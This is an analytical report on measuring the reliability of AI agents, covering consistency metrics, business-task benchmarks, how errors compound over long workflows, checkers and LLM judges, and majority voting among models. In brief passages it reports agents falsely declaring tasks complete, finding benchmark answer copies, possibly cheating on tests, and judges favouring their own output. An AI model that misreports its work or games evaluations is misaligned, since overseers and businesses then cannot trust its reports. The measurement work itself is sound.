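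In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. The researchers argue that agents have none of these yet, and they present their metrics as a working substitute. The metrics cover only part of dependability, since availability and maintainability depend mostly on the software and servers around the agent. A higher score is also not always better. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be very consistent but not very useful, and an agent that can reach a goal by several routes may cope better with obstacles.

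### How the Princeton group tested agents

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer, consults a policy and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

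Every agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. Another test changed the names and formats of the data that tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the logs for rule violations, so the safety results depend on another LLM's judgment.

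To test robustness to faults, the researchers injected faults into tool calls with probability 0.2, mostly timeouts, server errors and rate limits. But in the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent as failures. A high score on this metric therefore doesn't show that an agent can handle an unreliable payment provider. Dedicated fault-injection studies test this more severely.

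Benchmark quality also affects the results. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks both inaccurate and overconfident. Princeton lists an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability of 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 50 airline tasks, compared with 71.8% and 0.78 on the 26 verified ones. The group also had to repair its GAIA setup because agents could find the answers in an input file or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, and a missing software import had made them fail every task with an Excel file.

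### What the scores show

The table gives results from the tracker as of November 2026, averaged over both benchmarks, for five of the agents and for the least accurate of the 15.

| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Fault robustness | Prompt robustness | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
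| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Least accurate agent | 16.7% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Small differences on that benchmark mean little because a single airline task accounts for almost four points of accuracy, but the larger patterns are clearer.

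Consistency has improved much less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. For example, Google's smaller Flash models have higher outcome consistency than the Pro models listed beside them. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Part of the pattern arises because an agent that can't do a task fails it every time, and the formula counts that as perfect consistency. This is how the least accurate agent reaches 0.80.

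Agents were also better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. Across the 15 agents, scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for kinds of action and from 0.58 to 0.78 for order. The refund agent, for example, might check the policy before the payment on one day and after it on another. An auditor would accept only one of these orders, even if both runs ended with the right refund.

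On τ-bench, the best agents resemble agent A more than agent B. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, whereas agent B's consistency would be about 0.49 over the same number of runs. Most of GPT-5.5's failures must therefore be on tasks it fails nearly every time. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, had a similar consistency (0.80) but a much lower accuracy (60.3%), according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 is less consistent on GAIA, where Princeton gives it a combined score of 0.61 for outcomes, actions and resources, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks.

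Most agents handled the injected faults and the format changes almost perfectly. Rewording reduced accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its normal accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording matters less for airline requests because they lead to a short list of valid actions however the customer phrases them. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to a different web search, and later steps then build on the misreading.

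Newer models state confidence levels that are, on average, closer to their real success rates, although overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench. They have improved less at telling which tasks they have failed. Random guessing would get a discrimination score of 0.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate agent in the study, gets 0.54. An agent can get a respectable Brier score despite this weakness. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, but an agent with the same accuracy that stated 79.5% confidence every time would have scored about 0.837. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to a person may therefore miss many failures.

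Rule violations have become rarer, and the most capable model from each provider followed the rules best. The most common violation in τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in about 6% of its airline tasks, a rate that a business would want to see. Its safety score was still 0.96 because the formula multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity.

### Benchmarks of business work

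Companies want agents to do much more than answer GAIA questions and handle airline bookings. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on work that spans several business applications. A task might require the agent to find a customer in a sales database, follow a policy document and update a calendar, without being told which interfaces to use. Shepard and Salimans both work for Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes more than 600 private tasks in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, with 47 simulated applications. The scoring software checks only the data the agent leaves behind, not its final message, so falsely reporting success does not improve an agent's score.

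Scores started very low and rose fast. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 9.9% on April 21, 2026, according to Mostly Serious' *MSAI Benchmark Brief*. LLM Stats lists a later model, Claude Fable 5, at 17.4%. By late 2026, Zapier listed 65% for Gemini 4 Neon in finance and 43.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in human resources. Zapier's figures are the best results in single domains, so they aren't strictly comparable with April's overall score, but the improvement is far too large for that difference to explain.

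Some agents probably lose marks by stopping too soon. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm that runs its own version of the benchmark, found that xAI's Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns (13) but scored lower than models that worked longer. The firm thinks Grok 4.3 is more likely to be declaring tasks complete too early than finishing them efficiently.

Low scores on this benchmark don't mean that agents fail at most office work, because *AutomationBench* deliberately uses workflows that are difficult to set up, found partly through complaints from users of Zapier's own agents. Its private tasks are harder still. Scores are also low on APEX-Agents, another demanding benchmark, where Claude Opus 5 led in the summer of 2026 with 43.5% on a single attempt, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. Mercor's *Claude Sonnet 5 earns #3 spot on APEX-SWE* describes the APEX-Agents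 tasks as long assignments of the kind done in investment banking and management consulting.

These are all accuracy figures, so they can't show whether an agent is more like A or B. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* comes closer, because it separates tasks a model sometimes passes from tasks it always fails. Toloka sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in their models.

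Toloka also found that when a GPT or Claude model failed a task it could sometimes pass, every failing run got the same field wrong in the same way about 74% of the time. In those cases, the runs differed only in whether the agent made that error. In 28% to 45% of their failed runs, models other than OpenAI's reported that they were done. The GPT models did so less often, mainly because they rarely announced completion on any run.

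### Do the newest models change the picture?

Nobody has yet published the twelve metrics for the current generation of models. In late November 2026, the newest entries on Princeton's tracker were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May. AutomationBench scores show that the newer models are clearly more capable. The evidence on their reliability is thinner and comes from tests that repeat each task only a few times.

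One of these tests gives an encouraging result. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model three times on each of 21 maintenance tasks for a web application built with Ruby on Rails. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. It failed one task all three times, and its other two failures were on one or two other tasks, so it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. Its pass^3 was therefore 86% or 90%, only slightly below its accuracy of 92%.

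Its outcome consistency by the Princeton formula would be between 0.92 and 0.96, higher than that of any agent on the tracker. However, an agent looks more consistent over three runs than over five, and the tasks were small. Ruby on Rails (2026) describes each as depending on a single feature of the framework. The task that separated the models most sharply in the August round was to erase a user's account data, with no clear indication of where to stop. Models passed it in only 8 of 24 runs. Many business requests are similarly open-ended.

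A newer model can also be less reliable than the one it replaces. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on the same private tasks with matching settings. GPT-5.6 did worse in both single and repeated runs, although it was ahead on some public benchmarks. Toloka tested the two models at different times and could not rule out changes in OpenAI's servers as the cause. Either cause would have made the agent less reliable for a company that rents its model.

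### Would enough capability make reliability work unnecessary?

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't show how an agent will respond to a reworded request. Some people argue that separate measurement is a waste of effort because better models will solve the problem. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by stating 100% confidence. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice, since current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones.

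The objection still has force, because an agent's accuracy limits how inconsistent it can be, even below 100%. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. For short, well-defined tasks on which models already reach 95% to 99% accuracy, capability largely determines consistency.

The Princeton data also support the objection because the six agents with the highest overall reliability are the six with the highest accuracy. The claim that reliability has improved only slightly depends partly on the scale. Even the least accurate agent has an overall reliability score of 0.69, which leaves little room to rise. The best agent scores 0.87, which cuts the gap to a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13.

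Much of this agreement between accuracy and reliability comes from the Brier score, though, which tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at recognizing its own errors. GPT-5.5 and the least accurate agent have the same combined consistency score, 0.72, although GPT-5.5 solves 71% of the tasks and the other agent 17%. So a company can't infer from a model's accuracy how consistently it will behave.

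Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe an agent's errors are. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day with 99% accuracy gets ten wrong, whether those refunds are off by a few cents or overpay customers a hundredfold. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with 90% accuracy and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but would be unacceptable if it acted alone.

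Toloka found that a new model version or a higher reasoning setting mostly fixed tasks on which the agent had sometimes succeeded. Of the tasks that an agent had failed every time, 93% to 99% still failed after the upgrade. The rapid rise in AutomationBench scores suggests that several generations of models can remove many such failures. But a single upgrade would make the shop's agent more like agent A, with fewer random errors and almost the same cases that it always gets wrong. Retrying won't help with those cases, so the shop has to find them and handle them another way.

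## How do errors build up over a long workflow, and how far can checking stop them?

Benchmarks score an agent on whole tasks, but a company that designs its own workflow often starts with an estimate of the agent's success rate on a single step. It needs to know what that rate implies for a case that takes 50 steps.

If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single wrong step spoils the result, the workflow succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Engineers call this Lusser's law, and an article published by O'Reilly applies it to chains of agents. With *p* = 0.98, all the steps succeed 82% of the time in a ten-step workflow, but only 36% of the time in a 50-step one. To complete 50 steps 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of 99.8% per step, or about a tenth as many errors.

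### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The formula assumes the same risk of failure at every step. The best-known test of this assumption uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people need for each of its tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures how difficult the work is rather than how long the agent runs.

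*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

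People succeeded at long tasks more often than they would have if their risk of failure per hour were constant. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant risk would give a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's essay gives the implied rate as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the results may combine people of different ability.

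In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on tasks of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ). The risk of failure at each moment is constant if *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

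The shape of the curve relating success to task length matters most at the high success rates that businesses need. If an agent completes 12-hour tasks half the time, a constant risk of failure implies that it can complete tasks of about ten minutes 99% of the time. A Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 reduces that to 37 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that estimates of the 99% horizon are very uncertain.

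The risk of error per step can appear to fall over a workflow even when it stays constant within each case, so a falling curve doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose half of a shop's cases are easy, with a 0.5% risk of error per step, and half are hard, with a 5% risk. After 50 steps, 78% of the easy cases and 8% of the hard ones are still correct, or 43% overall. Putting the average risk of 2.75% into the formula would give only 25%. The overall risk appears to fall because most of the hard cases fail early, which leaves mostly easy ones.

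METR's tasks differ in difficulty even when they are similar in length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve of METR's or Hamilton's type can't rule out a risk that rises within each task. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the risk falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for the leading models in the older of two data sets. But these results assume that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task, and Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

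### What the current horizons can tell a company

The tasks METR used to measure agents became too short for the most capable ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). METR's initial estimates for that model in February, before it corrected a fitting error, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

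*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had already found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It had too little data to measure 95% horizons. Measuring 99% horizons would require many more very short tasks.

Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, although a constant risk per minute would make the longer tasks 15 times as risky. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in them could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

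Real work can be much harder than METR's benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A company therefore has to measure its own workflow's success rate rather than read it off METR's chart.

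### Why real runs depart from the formula

An agent succeeds more often than the formula predicts if it notices its own mistakes in time. If it repairs half of them before they do harm, its success rate rises from 98% to 99% per step and from 36% to 61% over 50 steps. METR staff who read failed runs found that newer models adapted to mistakes markedly better than an older GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. This ability is still inconsistent, since the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs rarely acted on visible evidence of an error.

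An agent does worse than the formula predicts if earlier steps make later ones harder. The refund agent might note "customer returned the lamps" when only one came back. That note stays in the prompt and makes a wrong payment more likely later. If step reliability drops from 98% to 96% halfway through a 50-step case, the success rate is 22% instead of 36%.

Making a task longer can by itself make a model less accurate on the same steps. Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at lengths of 48 and 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second. A company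 that tests steps in isolation may therefore overestimate the per-step success rate, *p*.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and posed the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to its level on short tasks. Zhao tested small models on arithmetic, not agents using tools, but the finding suggests splitting a long case into short tasks that each start from a checked result.

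### Adding a check and a retry

Suppose the framework checks every step and repeats any step that fails the check. The share of wrong results that the check catches is its detection coverage, *c*. Assume for now that the check never rejects a correct result and that each retry succeeds with the same probability *p* as the first attempt.

Let *r* be the probability that the step ends with a correct result. The first attempt is correct with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)*c*, it is wrong and the check catches it, so the step starts again with the same chance *r* of ending well. This gives *r* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c* *r*, and therefore

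*r* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*c*).

For *p* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.9, *r* is 0.98/0.982 ≈ 0.998, and all 50 steps succeed 90% of the time instead of 36%. The retries add less than 2% to the number of attempts. O'Reilly uses a simpler formula, *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which assumes that every detected error gets repaired. It also gives 0.998 here, but for a weak agent with *p* = 0.6, it gives 0.96 instead of 0.94.

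| Coverage of the check | Step reliability | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 98% | 82% | 36% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.0% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

Undetected errors limit how reliable a long workflow can be, because they trigger no retry and so allowing more retries can't remove them. If *p* is the probability that the agent gets a step right and *c* is the check's coverage, the share of errors it catches, then the rate of undetected errors per step is roughly (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Halving the check's misses therefore helps about as much as halving the agent's errors. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% lets a workflow be ten times as long with the same success rate.

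Retries are often not independent, because agents tend to repeat the same error on the same case, as Toloka found. In the worst case, a retry never helps. If checks then caught 90% of errors, 36% of 50-step runs would still succeed, about 57% would stop at a detected error, and about 6% would continue past an undetected first error. Checking would add no correct results, but it would turn most silent failures into visible ones that staff can handle.

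False alarms mostly slow the workflow down. If the check also rejects 10% of correct results at random, the framework needs about 13% more attempts than with no check, and reliability hardly changes. But if the check rejects the same correct result every time, the step never finishes.

Checking only at the end is less effective. With the same 90% coverage and a complete restart after each detected error, the 50-step workflow would succeed 85% of the time and take 2.3 full runs on average. A restart is also impossible if the agent has already sent a payment.

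A late check also gives less information. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) points out that a sound check on several steps certifies all of them if it passes, but if it fails, it identifies the wrong step only when every other step is already known to be correct. The paper's theory assumes that a check may give no answer but never approves something false, so it doesn't cover confidently wrong outputs.

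### What different checks can catch

The formula needs a value for *c*, and this depends on what the check compares the agent's output with. The €90 refund for one €45 lamp shows the differences:

| Check | Compares the output with | Catches the €90? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | required fields, types and ranges | No, 90 is a valid amount |
| Business rule | a limit such as the order total | No, 90 is the order total |
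| Reconciliation | another record of the payment | No, the agent copied 90 into the ledger |
| Tests | prepared cases with known answers | Only if a test covers partial returns |
| System of record | the warehouse's list of returned items | Yes, only one lamp came back |
| LLM judge | its own reading of the order and policy | Perhaps |

Schema validation takes little computation and catches every missing required field. Pydantic, a Python library, lets developers define the permitted fields and values, and a companion tool, Instructor, makes the model try again until its output fits or it runs out of retries. The 90% catch rate in O'Reilly's example is an assumption, and a schema could reach it only if nine in ten errors broke the schema's rules. Forced retries can also do harm, because an agent without an order number may eventually invent one that passes validation, and the error then goes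 unnoticed.

Business rules catch well-formed values that break a known limit. Their coverage depends on how closely they match the policy. A rule that a refund may not exceed the price of the items returned would have stopped the €90 refund, if the number of items came from the warehouse rather than the agent. Reconciliation can find a payment without a ledger entry, or the reverse, but only if the two records come from separate sources.

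Tests work well for code, which the framework can run before anyone uses it, but code can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. A shop can also test its refund agent on old cases before release, but those tests don't check the payments it makes afterward.

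When a fact has a system of record, meaning a database that the company treats as authoritative for it, comparison with that database is the strongest of these checks. The checking software should query the database directly, because a figure from the agent may already contain the error. Companies use LLM judges to assess things that no database records, such as whether a customer's complaint is reasonable or whether a reply answers the question.

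### How good are LLM judges?

GPT-4 missed most of its own invalid plans in an experiment in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) uses the experiment as its running example, with data from a study by Valmeekam and colleagues. When GPT-4 judged 100 of its own plans, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. Its coverage, the share of invalid plans it caught, was therefore 7/45, or 16%. Checking lowered the share of invalid plans from 45% of all plans to 41% of those accepted.

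A conventional program that checked each plan against the puzzle's rules did far better. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, and 88 were valid after it revised the rejected ones using the program's feedback. The program identified the other 12 as invalid, but GPT-4 did not fix them, so even excellent checking can't guarantee a repair.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the 16% figure is not an estimate for a current judge. Later results still give reasons for caution, especially on tasks with no exact answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November update were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task is very different from judging refunds, but software can't verify either judgment exactly.

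Judges can also respond to irrelevant details. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a study by Ullah and colleagues in which GPT-4 looked for security flaws in code. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Ghanem also cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models recognize and favor their own output.

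O'Reilly recommends showing a judge several candidate answers side by side, arguing that ranking them is easier than scoring one answer alone. It gives no measurements, and ranking can't help if every candidate contains the same error.

An LLM judge can still be useful as a filter. METR uses LLMs, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs in which an agent may have cheated, and several people then review the flagged runs. The reviewers can correct false alarms, but they won't see unflagged runs. To estimate what share of errors the judge catches, a company would also have to check a random sample of the cases the judge approved.

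### When the checker makes the same mistake

Multiplying the agent's error rate by the checker's miss rate gives the rate of escaped errors only if the two fail independently. Ghanem gives the general rule, which builds on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on software versions. For a case *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the agent makes an error and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error escapes is the average of *b* times the average of *t*, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the agent are also hard for the checker.

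Suppose a tenth of refunds are partial returns. The agent errs on 20% of those and never on the rest, so its overall error rate is 2%. The checker misses 55% of errors planted in partial returns and 5% of errors planted elsewhere, so its overall miss rate is 10%. Because all of the agent's errors are in partial returns, where the checker is weakest, 1.1% of refunds are wrong and undetected. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the figure would be 0.2%. The checker's coverage of the agent's errors is therefore 45%, not 90%, and with *c* = 0.45 the formula gives only 57% for 50 steps.

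Ghanem proposes measuring whether a checker's errors are independent of the producer's by dividing the checker's miss rate on the producer's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means independence, and here it is 5.5. A team that tests its checker only on planted errors would not find this dependence.

Two models from different companies may still have learned from much the same public text. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike. Separate organizations don't guarantee independence if both license the same model. A human reviewer who reads the agent's answer before forming a view is no longer fully independent.

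Errors in the specification are the hardest to catch. If the shop wrongly tells both the agent and the judge to "refund the order amount", the judge will compare the €90 refund with the order total and approve it. Even a perfect judge would approve it, because the payment matches the instruction. Software tests written from that instruction would also pass.

A check can catch such an error only if it starts from what the shop actually wants. Ghanem therefore leaves authority over the specification with people, and suggests having the owner of the requirement review it and plant test cases at that level. For example, the shop's refunds manager could work out the right amount for a few dozen real cases, including partial returns, before seeing the agent's prompt or answers.

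## Does asking several models and taking a vote make the result more reliable?

A company that doesn't trust one model to check another could give the same task to several models and use the majority answer. Suppose three models each get 2% of refund amounts wrong, independently of one another. If *p* is each model's error rate, the probability that at least two are wrong on the same refund is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 0.12%. Like the arithmetic for checkers, this calculation assumes independent errors, an assumption software engineers were testing in the 1980s.

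### N-version programming

Identical copies of a program share its design faults, so Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1978, in which separate teams write *N* versions from the same specification. All versions run on each input, and a voter returns the majority's output. If the versions fail rarely and independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as *N* grows.

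Writing *N* versions of a program costs about *N* times as much as writing one, so interest in N-version programming was long limited mostly to safety-critical systems, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). LLMs have made programs so cheap to produce that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then Knight and Leveson ran all of them on the same million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence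 would predict. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Programs written by teams that never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Ghanem's covariance rule for agents and checkers builds on a result by Eckhardt and Lee (1985) for separately written programs. If a newly written version fails on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*), two versions both fail on it with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over inputs, this equals the square of the mean of *θ* plus the variance of *θ*, so any variation in difficulty raises the joint failure rate above the square of the mean.

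Suppose a tenth of refunds are partial returns, and each model gets 20% of those wrong and the rest of the refunds right. The overall error rate is 2%, as before. But a vote among three models now gets about 1% of refunds wrong instead of 0.12%, because all the errors fall on the same kind of case. If each model got 60% of partial returns wrong, the vote would get about 65% of them wrong.

Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods and showed that this makes joint failures less likely. For LLMs, the practical question is whether using a different model or programming language changes the method enough to have this effect.

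### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification and the same 200-test entry requirement. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, and each combination made one attempt at writing the program. Forty-eight programs passed. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

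In the million tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. The excess would look even larger without one very poor program that raises the expected number. The 13 programs written in Pascal had 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected if they failed independently.

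Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them and can be enormous when the points are almost in a line. The mistake appeared in all three languages, so changing the language did not remove it.

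Ron and colleagues still found that voting helped when they formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and took the majority output. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. About 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Voting protected mainly against picking an unusually bad program. One program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the failures in the collection, and in a trio the other two usually outvote it. Voting did little about the shared mistake. If 18 of the 48 programs had it, which fits the published counts, a program picked at random would have it with probability 37.5%, and a trio would contain at least two such programs with probability 31%. The trios that still failed did so on about 416 tests on average, close to the 419 on which the shared mistake shows up.

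### Better than the average member, worse than the best

In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion. They had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they simulated votes among the rest. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five.

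To judge those gains, the researchers calculated how much voting would have added if failures had been independent. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of that gain, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and mixing prompts hardly helped. No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, scored 0.97.

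Programs can also look more diverse than they are. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, instead of the arrangement of values in it. A company that compared only which tests each program failed would have overestimated how independent the programs were.

Questions about law show a similar pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

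Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help". Ron and colleagues call it useful. The results are compatible, because the two groups compare the vote with different things:

| Study | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues, failures per million tests | 387 | 131 (three programs) | 0 |
| Nogueira and colleagues, reliability | 0.88 | 0.91 (five programs) | 0.98 |
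| Manrique and colleagues, accuracy | 75% | 84.3% (15 models) | 90.5% |

In all three studies, the vote did better than the average model but worse than the best one. On Colombian law, it did better than 11 of the 15 models. So the value of a vote depends on whether the company can tell which model is best.

Testing models on questions with known answers can sometimes identify the best one. The 305 law questions were enough to show that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than each of the other models, but not to rank the next three. A shop that knows the correct amounts for several hundred past refunds could run the same kind of comparison, and would then do better to use the most accurate model than to pay for 15 answers per refund.

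Rare faults are much harder to find this way. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a 95% chance of seeing it fail would take about 7,000 tests. Even the worst program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, which failed about 1% of the time, had a 12% chance of passing the entry tests. When the candidates all look equally good, a vote is a reasonable safeguard.

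### How much does diversity help?

Adding voters helps little if their errors are correlated. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula in which *N* votes are equivalent to about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones if every pair of votes has correlation *ρ*. For *ρ* = 0.5, fifteen votes are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than two.

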